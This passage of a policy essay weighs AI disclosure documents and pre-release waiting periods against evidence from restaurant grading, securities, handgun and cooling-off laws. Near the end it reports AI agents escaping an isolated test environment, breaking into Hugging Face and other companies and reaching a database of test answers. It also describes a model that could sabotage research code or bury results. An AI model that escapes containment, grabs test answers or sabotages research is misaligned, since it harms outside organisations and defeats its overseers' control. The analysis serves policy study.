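The "informed minority" argument that Bakos and colleagues tested on software licences comes from Schwartz and Wilde's *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). Schwartz and Wilde thought lawmakers should ask whether enough consumers compared offers to keep the market competitive, rather than whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well, as lawmakers usually did.

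Their example is a market for electric clothes dryers. Suppose each dryer costs a shop $200, competition holds the price at $400, and no customer would pay more than $500. With 30 customers a month, the shop earns 30 × $200 = $6,000, which just covers its fixed costs. If it raises the price to $500, it earns $300 on each dryer but loses every customer who compares prices. If 10 of the 30 compare prices, it sells 20 dryers and still earns $6,000. If only five do, it sells 25 and earns $7,500.

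The general condition for a competitive price is:

Share of comparison shoppers ≥ 1 − F / (s × (L − c))

In this formula, F is the shop's fixed costs, s is the number of units it sells at its most efficient size, L is the most that customers will pay and c is the cost of one unit. For the dryers, this gives 1 − 6,000 / (30 × 300), or one third. Schwartz and Wilde cite surveys suggesting that at least 35% of people buying such appliances visited two or more shops, so these buyers were probably keeping prices competitive for everyone else. If fewer buyers compared prices, some shops would keep the competitive price while others charged more and relied on customers who never compared. If very few did, prices would cluster near L.

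Judges and scholars extended the argument from prices to contract terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a restriction in a software licence partly because, in its view, competition among sellers protects consumers better than judges do by rewriting contracts. But checking a licence takes far more effort than checking a price, and only one or two software shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence. Bakos and colleagues estimated that sellers would probably still have no reason to improve their terms even if 10 to 100 times as many shoppers read them.

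One of the researchers on that study also compared more than 500 software contracts. She explains in an interview, NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, that the contracts buyers could see only after paying were no worse than those they could see beforehand. If careful buyers were pushing sellers to offer better terms, the terms shown before the sale should have been better. Her result also counts against the idea that a company writes fairer terms simply because it has to show them.

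Business customers could make the argument work better for AI, because it depends on how much revenue comes from customers who read the document. Suppose ten companies provide half of a developer's income from a hosted model, and each pays someone to read the disclosure document. Even with only ten readers among millions of users, the share of revenue from informed customers would be well above the one third needed in the dryer example.

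However, the developer knows who those ten companies are. It can negotiate with each separately, promise them a year's notice before it retires a model, and promise everyone else nothing. Schwartz and Wilde's argument assumes that sellers cannot separate careful buyers from careless ones.

The argument also depends on careful buyers wanting roughly what other people want. A security company may choose a model because it is good at finding software flaws, the same ability that worries the hospital in the earlier example. Schwartz and Wilde also dealt mainly with buyers who know, at least vaguely, what their options are. They said that economics had not yet solved the problem of buyers who are unaware of some options, such as a patient who does not know that a drug has dangerous side effects. A model with an ability that nobody expected raises the same problem.

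### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A letter grade in a restaurant's window gives diners the result of an inspection report that few of them would read. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results on a standard card, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

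Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. They also reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The hospital figures were especially important because inspectors might have become more generous, whereas a fall in illness suggested that kitchens were cleaner.

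The study became the standard example of disclosure that works. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the study's illness finding in 61% of the public debates over adoption that it identified.

Ho and his co-authors had also accepted that finding. They were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fluctuated too much to detect even a 20% fall reliably. To find out why Los Angeles differed, they collected California hospital data from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used data from 1995 to 1999.

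The longer series showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California. In Los Angeles, admissions peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the county introduced the cards in 1998. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had also introduced cards that year. None had, but the researchers found practically the same effect.

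Ho and colleagues also found an error in Jin and Leslie's statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because hygiene cards should not affect them. The table gives approximate percentage changes in hospital admissions after the cards were introduced, converted from the logarithms that Ho and colleagues report.

| Illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
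|---|---|---|
| Foodborne | −17% | −17% |
| Other digestive | +8% | +9% |

The two columns are almost identical, so the cards made no visible difference. But the original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, so it predicted a fall of about 5% in each for the rest of Southern California. Foodborne illness in Los Angeles seemed to have fallen unusually fast compared with that prediction, and other digestive illness seemed to have risen unusually fast. Together, the two errors produced an apparent effect of about a quarter. The error was smaller when the model compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, as Jin and Leslie did.

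Jin and Leslie defended the original result in a 2019 reply. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the cards might have had benefits outside the county. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) pointed out that the reply still used data from 1995 onwards and so missed the peak of the outbreak. Adding just two earlier years removed the effect.

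The critics have the stronger case, because spillovers could explain the data only if the cards had reduced illness about as much in counties that did not use them as in the county that did.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that diners responded to the cards still stands. It is harder to tell whether restaurants became cleaner, because the fall in illness was the main reason for thinking that lenient grading did not explain the higher inspection scores. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors have grown more lenient over time. It also cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

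Other public ratings have had mixed results. Among the studies that Ho and colleagues review, one found that nursing home ratings led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was minimal. Another found that school grades briefly affected local house prices, until buyers saw how much the grades varied from year to year.

A letter grade for AI models would have a weaker basis than the restaurant grades, which were inconsistent but came from officials who had inspected the kitchens. A rating service that relied on an unverified disclosure document would be grading the developer's account of its own model. It could count the items marked "not tested" or check whether the developer had described its methods. A high grade would then mean that the developer had filled in the form well, but many customers would take it to mean that the model was safe.

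### Journalists, evaluators and rating services

The signal also has to appear where people make their choices. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco. When Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the pages of the restaurants with the worst scores reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert became less likely to receive another, so at least some of them seem to have responded.

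Similarly, a website where businesses compare AI models could list what each developer has not tested beside its prices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, described earlier, already scores developers out of 100, but customers do not see the score when they sign up. An A hygiene grade raised a Los Angeles restaurant's revenue by about 5%, but nobody has shown that a good transparency score has a comparable effect on an AI developer's revenue.

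A simple grade should also not replace the detailed record. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier article on restaurant grading, argues that detailed inspection data let intermediaries examine how well a food safety programme works and explain it to consumers more persuasively. In the Los Angeles dispute, other researchers could test the illness finding only because they could obtain hospital records, and even then nearly 15 years passed before anyone did. An AI law should therefore keep the full document public even if most people see only a summary.

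Some people do read system cards closely. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. The group had compared the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with OpenAI's published safety framework, and argued that the company had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group needed only these two public documents to make its argument, but it compared them after the release, when the most it could achieve was an investigation or a change to later models.

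A missing card can also attract attention. After xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, and xAI published a card in August. The criticism may have prompted xAI to publish, or xAI may have planned to do so anyway, but in either case publishing the card did not itself make the model safer.

Outsiders have had clearer effects when they could test a model before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic did more work on the model before its release in May 2025 and reported Apollo's advice in the system card. The government testers and the METR researcher mentioned earlier also found weaknesses through private access. Cases in which a developer changed a model after somebody read its published card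 are much harder to find.

Developers usually publish a model's card on launch day. A waiting period would give a group like the Midas Project time to raise an objection before release. But restaurant critics and hygiene inspectors have income that does not depend on the restaurant they are judging, while a watchdog group may not have staff free in the two weeks when a developer files. A law that relies on intermediaries should therefore consider who will pay them.

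### Effects on the company that writes the document

A company may change its behaviour because it has to put something in writing, even if hardly anyone reads it. This is hard to test because a new disclosure rule usually informs the public and pressures managers at the same time.

An American rule required mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in those reports, although the public could already find the records elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9%, which suggests a trade-off between safety and productivity.

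Investors may have read the records for the first time, so this does not prove that writing alone is enough. But the rule revealed nothing new, and the miners it protected were probably not studying their employers' financial reports.

Water suppliers provide similar evidence. Federal law requires them to report to customers each year on the quality of their drinking water, and the larger ones have had to mail the report to every household. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found that Massachusetts suppliers that had to mail reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households usually cannot switch suppliers, so lost sales are an unlikely explanation. Suppliers may have feared complaints, or managers may have paid more attention to problems they would have to describe to every customer. Suppliers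 also do much of the testing themselves, so their records could overstate how much the water improved.

These results are more encouraging for AI disclosure than those on software contracts. A licence lists terms the seller has chosen deliberately, and a seller who wants harsh terms has little reason to be embarrassed by them. A safety record can draw a manager's attention to a problem she had not noticed or had been putting off. The disclosures most likely to change an AI developer's behaviour are therefore those that report failures, such as accidents and missing tests. A list of intended uses would probably change very little.

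Companies can also respond in harmful ways. Ho and colleagues cite a study of public report cards on heart surgery, which concluded that the cards made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can improve her published results by avoiding the sickest people. Similarly, a developer could run an easier version of a hacking test, or stop testing once it got a result it liked.

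Making the document compulsory may matter less than giving it a standard format. Some cities in Los Angeles County were slow to adopt the display rule, so for a while their restaurants received a grade card but could choose whether to show it. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores improved almost as much in those cities as in cities where display was compulsory. In theory, a restaurant with an A will show its card, which makes customers suspicious of restaurants that don't, so a restaurant with a B is better off showing its card too.

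But the restaurants probably expected display to become compulsory soon, and Jin and Leslie warned against making too much of the similarity. The theory also assumes that customers can verify what they see at no cost. Restaurants could not choose their own grades, and mining companies could not choose their own numbers because government inspectors issued the citations. AI developers, however, fill in their own forms. The best evidence that disclosure changes the discloser's behaviour therefore comes mostly from information that someone else had checked, and much less from unverified statements like those in an AI document.

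### Reading by software

Companies repeat most of their annual reports each year, so people can easily miss the few changes that a computer would find. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the regular reports that American public companies filed between 1995 and 2014 with their earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording tended to do worse afterwards. An investor who bought shares in the companies with few changes and bet against those with large changes would have earned up to 1.88% a month in excess returns. Changes in the sections on lawsuits, risks and senior executives were especially informative.

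Share prices did not react when the companies filed the reports. They moved only months later, when the bad news came out some other way. Professional investors with a great deal of money at stake had apparently overlooked information that was already public.

A fixed form would let a program reliably compare a developer's new document with its last one within seconds and list every score that fell, every safeguard that disappeared and every result that became "not tested". If this were done on the first day of a waiting period, people could spend the rest of it asking why those things changed. The comparison is much less reliable if a developer can move its safety tests from one part of a long system card to another. Illinois already requires machine-readable risk summaries, which is a step toward a fixed form.

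Language models can also summarise the prose. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev used ChatGPT to summarise parts of companies' annual reports and their conference calls with investors. The summaries were often more than 70% shorter than the originals, and their tone explained the stock market's reaction better than the tone of the full text. But they also exaggerated the tone of the originals, whether positive or negative. That might help an investor, but a hospital needs to know exactly which kind of software is at risk, and a summary could easily drop that detail.

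The AI Disclosures Project compares disclosures to the standard messages that computers exchange on the internet, which let independent parties act without asking a central authority. It also suggests that developers could share private information with trusted intermediaries, perhaps including software, that would reveal it only to people with a right to know. The proposal describes how a disclosure system might work between machines, but it does not test whether such a system would catch a misleading answer.

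Companies already write for machines. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) found that companies whose reports attracted more automated downloads made them easier for computers to process. These companies also began to avoid negative words after researchers published a widely used list of them. A program looking for bad news would have found less of it even if the companies' prospects were the same.

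AI developers would be unusually good at writing documents that language models summarize favorably. They could run a draft through several models, see which sentences were flagged as concerning, and rewrite them until the summaries sounded calm. They also supply many of the models that readers would use, so a customer might ask a developer's own product to assess the developer's document. Fixed answers such as numbers, dates and "yes" or "no" leave less room for careful wording than paragraphs do, although a developer can still choose a test that makes its model look good.

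### When the harm falls on someone else

Buyers who read a disclosure document carefully offer almost no protection to people outside the sale. Every customer could read every page and still have no reason to pay more for a safeguard that protects a stranger's payroll system from hackers. Some customers would prefer a model that is better at hacking. The exception is a buyer who is also a potential victim, such as a bank that uses a model and worries about attackers using it too. But even a bank that refuses to buy the model can't stop an attacker from buying it.

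A public grade fails for a similar reason if its only effect is on sales. A diner who saw a C in Los Angeles could avoid getting ill by eating elsewhere, but a hospital that never bought the model cannot protect itself by choosing another. Journalists and evaluators could still help the hospital by sending it a specific warning instead of a grade. They could also persuade legislators, employees or large customers to pressure the developer on other people's behalf, though this is slower and less certain than the pressure of lost sales.

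The mining study suggests that a duty to write the document can work even if the people at risk never read it. But managers must have reason to expect some consequence, whether from an investor, a court or their own staff. A developer that expects none can accurately describe a danger to strangers and release the model anyway.

Software is useful to bystanders only if it searches for things that matter to them. An investor's program would search a document for threats to the developer's profits, and might fail to flag a sharp improvement in the model's hacking ability or even classify it as good news. A hospital association could instead run a program that checked only the items on hacking and safeguards and alerted its members on the day of filing. This would cost very little per hospital, and hospital staff wouldn't have to look for the document.

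For some dangers, the people best placed to act are third parties rather than customers or victims. Guha and colleagues warn that AI rules can be badly matched to the harm they are meant to prevent. Their example is biological weapons, where controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may work better than controls on language models. A supplier of synthetic DNA would not normally read an AI developer's disclosure document. But if someone sent it the page showing that a new model gave much better help with pathogens, it could tighten its customer checks before the model was released.

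## What would a waiting period before release achieve, and what would it cost?

A waiting period between the disclosure document and the release gives people time to act before the model comes out. Readers can study the document, and a court or agency can intervene. Defenders can repair their systems, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can tighten its customer checks. The wait may also slow down a developer that is rushing. Two weeks can be more than enough for some of these uses and far too short for others.

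Two weeks is enough to read even a long document, but often not to check it by experiment. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long outside testers get and how long they need. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Two weeks normally contain ten business days. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, worked on it for three weeks, and shared preliminary results six days before release, and it had the model itself to work with, not just a document.

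How much a waiting period helps defenders depends on what they have to repair. A hospital can use the time to install patches it has been putting off, but its software suppliers may need months to fix flaws that nobody knew about. Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, normally gives a supplier 90 days before it publishes the details. It also tells the supplier exactly what is wrong, whereas a reader of the disclosure document learns only that a model has become better at finding flaws.

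A judge can hear an emergency request within days, but only from someone who has a legal claim against the release, and the waiting period does not create one. The scheme also has no extension, so an agency that becomes worried on day 12 cannot get another week.

A fixed waiting period prevents a developer from moving up a launch at the last minute to beat a rival. If a company hears that its rival will launch on Thursday, a 14-day wait stops it from launching on Wednesday unless it filed its disclosure document at least 14 days before that Wednesday. The wait is less effective against steady commercial pressure, because a company will build it into the schedule and may file while its staff are still tired and hurried from finishing the model.

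Some developers hold models back until they meet set conditions, rather than for a fixed number of days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. A good review can hold back a dangerous model for months and let a harmless one through quickly, whereas a fixed waiting period delays both equally. But the company decides when its own model has passed a review, while anyone can check whether it waited 14 days.

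### Waiting periods in other industries

American law already makes companies wait before many kinds of transaction.

| Wait | Length | What starts it | What may happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities registration | 20 days | A company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company may advertise the shares within limits but not sell them; SEC staff may ask for changes |
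| Merger notification | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer | The companies notify the FTC and the Department of Justice | The agencies may demand more information, which extends the wait, or sue; the companies stay separate |
| Mortgage closing | 3 business days | The borrower receives the final figures | The borrower may compare them with the estimate, ask for corrections or walk away |
| New chemicals | 90 days | The manufacturer notifies the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The EPA assesses the chemical and may restrict it |
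| New dietary ingredients | 75 days | The company sends its safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA may object, but the company needs no approval |

The mortgage and franchise rules both rely on a private reader. The mortgage wait is by far the shortest, and the franchise buyer gets 14 days. The longer waits give officials time to work, so neither of these two rules offers much support for a long wait during which officials have nothing to do.

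The rule for dietary ingredients is closest to the AI scheme, because the company may start selling once the waiting period ends, even if the FDA has not responded. But someone at the FDA is assigned to read the evidence, and the agency can act against an unsafe product later.

Two of these waits have become close to approval requirements. A 2016 amendment bars a manufacturer from producing a new chemical until the EPA has reached a finding, however long that takes. In securities, companies routinely file a clause that stops the 20 days from running out, then wait until SEC staff have no more comments. Companies can still let the 20 days expire, and some went public that way during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when few staff could review filings. A legislature that adopts an AI waiting period should expect similar pressure to turn it into a licence, particularly after the first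 accident that an official could have foreseen from the disclosure document.

### Handguns and cancelled contracts

The best evidence that a wait can change what people do comes from gun sales. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, examined every change in state waiting-period laws since 1970 and found that a delay between starting to buy a handgun and receiving it reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%. They also found a reduction when they compared states where a 1994 federal law temporarily imposed a wait with states where it did not. According to Bloomberg's *Hundreds Shot Dead Every Year Because States Don’t Have Waiting Periods*, the researchers estimated that the 17 jurisdictions with waits avoided about 750 gun homicides a year.

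The handgun laws worked without requiring anyone to read a document, which is encouraging for a scheme whose documents have few readers. But Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* notes that nobody knows exactly why they worked. Most researchers think that an angry or desperate buyer calms down. If so, the result hardly applies to a company that has planned a launch for months. The opportunity for the crime may also pass while the buyer waits. This explanation fits AI a little better, because a developer might lose its reason to hurry once it can no longer launch ahead of a rival's announcement.

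Rights to cancel have a much weaker record. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that must give customers time, usually three days, to cancel a contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports that more than two-thirds of the 155 businesses said customers never or almost never cancelled. Only five lost more than 10% of their customers to cancellations.

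Sellers may not remember cancellations accurately, and a low number of cancellations does not prove that the right is useless. In a Marketplace interview, *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that businesses might be offering better deals so that customers would not want to cancel. Older evidence favours the view that the right does little. At the FTC's 1971 hearings on door-to-door sales, a Michigan official described 68 complaints from consumers in a state that already had a right to cancel. Only seven of them had asked the seller to cancel within three business days.

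An experiment in Australia suggests that delay alone does not make buyers reconsider. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people who had a cooling-off period kept their original choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to go ahead.

Direct contact also mattered in Sovern's survey. Among sellers who gave only written notice of the right to cancel, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned it aloud. An AI law could apply this at little expense by requiring developers to email their business customers on the day they file, with the changed items at the top.

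Congress considered both kinds of delay for loans secured on a borrower's home. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the deal. The final Truth in Lending Act instead gave borrowers three days to cancel afterwards, and Sovern found no recorded reason for the change. Decades later, the mortgage wait in the table restored a delay before closing. The right to cancel is convenient for lenders because few people use it. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question on cost said the right had cost them little or nothing. A waiting period before AI releases would impose some cost on every developer at each release.

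### Restarting the clock

Developers have a reason to fix weaknesses they find during the waiting period, unless a fix restarts it. With a restart, fixing a weakness on day 9 of a 14-day wait would move the launch from day 14 to day 23. The developer might prefer to launch on day 14 and fix the weakness the next day, which would leave the public exposed to it for a day. A restart rule could also discourage developers from searching thoroughly for weaknesses during the wait.

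Existing laws differ on whether changing a disclosure restarts the waiting period. An amendment to a securities registration normally restarts the 20 days unless the SEC agrees otherwise, which would be harsh in a scheme where no official could waive the restart. Under the mortgage rule, only three changes give the borrower another three business days: an interest cost that has become inaccurate, a different type of loan, or a new penalty for early repayment. Other corrections only require a new form.

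An AI law could use a similar short list. The full wait would start again if the developer

- replaced the model with a more capable one
- removed or weakened a safeguard
- decided to publish the weights of a model it had described as hosted.

Strengthening a safeguard would require only an amendment. A rushed fix could still introduce a new vulnerability, but that risk seems smaller than the risk of discouraging fixes.

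The law also has to decide which updates need a wait, since a developer could split a large improvement into small ones. Anna Wang (2026) addresses this problem for internal use in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. She would compare each new version with the last model that completed its wait, not with the version just before it. Suppose an improvement of 10 points on some test triggers the rule and a developer adds 3 points a month. No monthly update reaches 10 points, but by the fourth month the model is 12 points above the last one that completed its wait, so the developer has to file.

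Urgent security fixes need an exception. If criminals discover how to switch off the safeguards of a model already in public use, a repair should not have to wait two weeks. The developer could install it at once and file the amendment the same day, provided the repair adds no new ability. The harder case is a new, more capable model that defenders need during an attack. Wang would let an auditor release one named version early for one specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the decision. Under the mortgage rule, by contrast, borrowers themselves can waive the wait by describing a genuine financial emergency in writing.

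The AI scheme has no auditor to judge whether an emergency is real, so a developer that could declare its own emergencies would probably do so often. The safest exception to the waiting period is therefore one that covers only repairs to models already on the market.

### Two weeks of a seven-week lead

The top AI model does not usually keep its lead for long. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top up to June 2026 was 49 days.

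A developer that waits while its rivals do not would therefore lose a large part of a typical lead.

| Wait | Share of a 49-day lead |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% |
| 30 days | 61% |
| 60 days | 122% |
| 90 days | 184% |

With a 60-day waiting period, a rival would usually overtake the model before anyone could buy it. These percentages are only a rough guide to lost revenue, because customers do not all switch on the day the index changes, and a developer that overtakes its own model may lose no customers.

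A developer loses much less by waiting if every rival has to wait too. Suppose one developer finishes a model on 1 March and a competitor finishes a better one on 19 April, 49 days later. If only the leader waits 14 days, it releases on 15 March and leads for 35 days. If both wait, they release on 15 March and 3 May, and the leader keeps its full 49-day lead. Both still start earning revenue from their new models two weeks later, although their older models keep selling in the meantime.

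Customers would always be using a model two weeks behind the best one ready for release. Globaia's chart of the same index shows the top score rising from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, or roughly half a point every two weeks. Most users would lose little from the delay, but a hospital or laboratory waiting for one particular ability could lose more.

A common wait also lets competitors see what is coming. A rival that reads the document on day 0 can cut its prices before the new model is on sale, but it cannot rush out its own model, because that model must wait too. The main difficulty is developers the law does not reach. A foreign company that releases its models without a delay would gain up to 14 days on every American developer, and people might download its model instead.

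Anthropic has offered some evidence of what it loses by delaying models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes an October 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he has also described more recent setbacks in launching models as "costly delays". Both are the company's own claims. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day in November when it announced a six-week delay to its next training run, though the blog post points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

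Anthropic's choices also fit the difference between waiting alone and waiting together. It adopted a 14-day wait on its own for using new models in AI research, while Amodei recommends a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic expected to lose nothing by waiting alone, it would have had little reason to start with such a short wait.

### Open weights and the First Amendment

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so any waiting period must come before publication. Besides a disclosure document, a law could require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for two weeks before publishing the weights, so that users and evaluators could try it while the company could still switch it off. This would cost a small open-weights developer more than a plain wait, because running a popular model for two weeks takes a lot of computing power.

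Open weights have one advantage for enforcement. Wang's proposal uses a hash, a short string computed from the weights that changes completely if anyone alters a single number. If a developer filed the hash with its disclosure document, anyone who downloaded the model could recompute it and confirm that the release was the version that went through the waiting period. Users of a hosted model can't run this check because they never see the weights.

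A waiting period would also face its most serious constitutional objection when it delays the publication of weights. The delay could be a prior restraint, a government measure that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume that such measures are invalid. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that a licensing rule for encryption software was a prior restraint on the programmer who wanted to publish his source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule, so the decision is not binding, but it shows how a court might treat a waiting period. People can read source code, so it looks more like speech than a model's billions of numerical weights do, and no court has settled whether weights count as speech.

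The waiting period involves no censor, since it applies to every model above the threshold, whatever its output, and ends automatically. That is a good answer to the usual complaint about prior restraints, that an official can suppress ideas he dislikes. The Supreme Court addressed that risk in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly and went to court to justify a ban.

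But a delay that treats everyone alike can still be too long. In *NAACP v. City of Richmond* (1984), the Ninth Circuit struck down a city rule requiring 20 days' notice of a march. Protesters often need to react to the news at once, while a model released two weeks late is nearly as useful. Even so, a judge would probably ask why the wait had to be 14 days rather than three, and the legislature would need better evidence than the franchise rule did. A wait for hosted models is easier to defend because it delays the sale of a service and leaves the developer free to publish whatever it likes about the model.

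### Break-ins before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models involved were a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and a more capable unreleased model, neither of which was ever available to the public. They escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment and got into a database that held, among other things, the answers to the test.

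A waiting period before release would have made no difference to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. It would not have had to give anyone a disclosure document, and the 14-day wait would not have begun. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

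Other developers had this problem too. The same article reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May, and Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test by an outside firm. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made the general argument more than a year earlier. Employees can misuse an unreleased model, the model can act against their wishes, and thieves can steal its weights even if the company is not using it. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, forecast them before training, and disclose more along the way.

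Wang's proposal of November 2026 would move the waiting period to this earlier stage. During training, a developer saves versions of a model, called checkpoints. Under her rule, the developer would send an auditor the hash of a checkpoint and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model work together.

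Training could continue during the wait. Wang considered blocking it, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that improvements in method would accumulate, allowing a sudden jump in capability later. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait, with a minimum capability level to exempt harmless models. A developer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would face a penalty.

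Her rule would give staff time to find problems before thousands of colleagues let a new model write code and run experiments. It would matter most for harm that builds up unnoticed. Transformer describes a model that could sabotage research code, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. But the rule would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in either, because it permits safety testing from the first day and the break-in happened during a test of dangerous abilities. That case called for better containment. OpenAI has since cut its research clusters off from the internet, added layers of isolation, and assigned teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

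Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower than Wang's. Tech Trenches notes that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and that the company decides which work counts. The blog also criticizes the lack of any way for outsiders to see whether the pause happens. A filed hash would establish the date and the identity of the model, but an auditor would still need usage records to know what the staff did with the model.

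It is not clear how much such waits would slow AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait before internal research use delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new generation of models, but it is only two to three times as long because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

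Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the danger point. Even then, six full waits would add up to only 84 days. The forecasting model depends on many guesses about the future. A wait that applied only to public release would presumably gain even less time, since it wouldn't slow internal research.

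A waiting period might also do harm. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a release without delaying internal use widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else knows about. As a result, outside researchers cannot study the best models, governments react late, and a few people hold more and more power. The author considers the argument tentative and concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for four months. A two-week wait would widen the gap much less, though a developer could spend all of it building the next model.

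In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to calculate that Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on AECI, a capability index, between late February and late September 2026. He would allow developers to use only publicly released models in their own AI research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require 90 days of public use before developers could use a model this way. He reasons that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to build its successor.

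That does not follow for every danger. A model that helps strangers make a biological weapon may be safe for a small group of vetted engineers to use. Patel replies that if a company's monitoring cannot catch customers misusing the model, the company should not trust that monitoring to catch a model sabotaging its own successor. But he would let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so 90 days of public use would reveal little about how the model behaves when doing it.

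A legislature could combine his rule with the disclosure scheme. The developer would file its document on day 0, release the model on day 14 and start using it to build the next one on day 104. Companies would then have a strong reason to release models sooner. For the 90 days after each release, the public would have a newer model than the one the company's researchers could use to develop new models.

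## What keeps the document truthful if no government checks it?

A waiting period is useful only if the disclosure document is accurate. If a hospital reads that a new model is poor at finding software flaws, it may put off patching its systems and end up worse off than if it had read nothing. Since no official checks the document before release, developers need some other reason to tell the truth.

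### Silence as bad news

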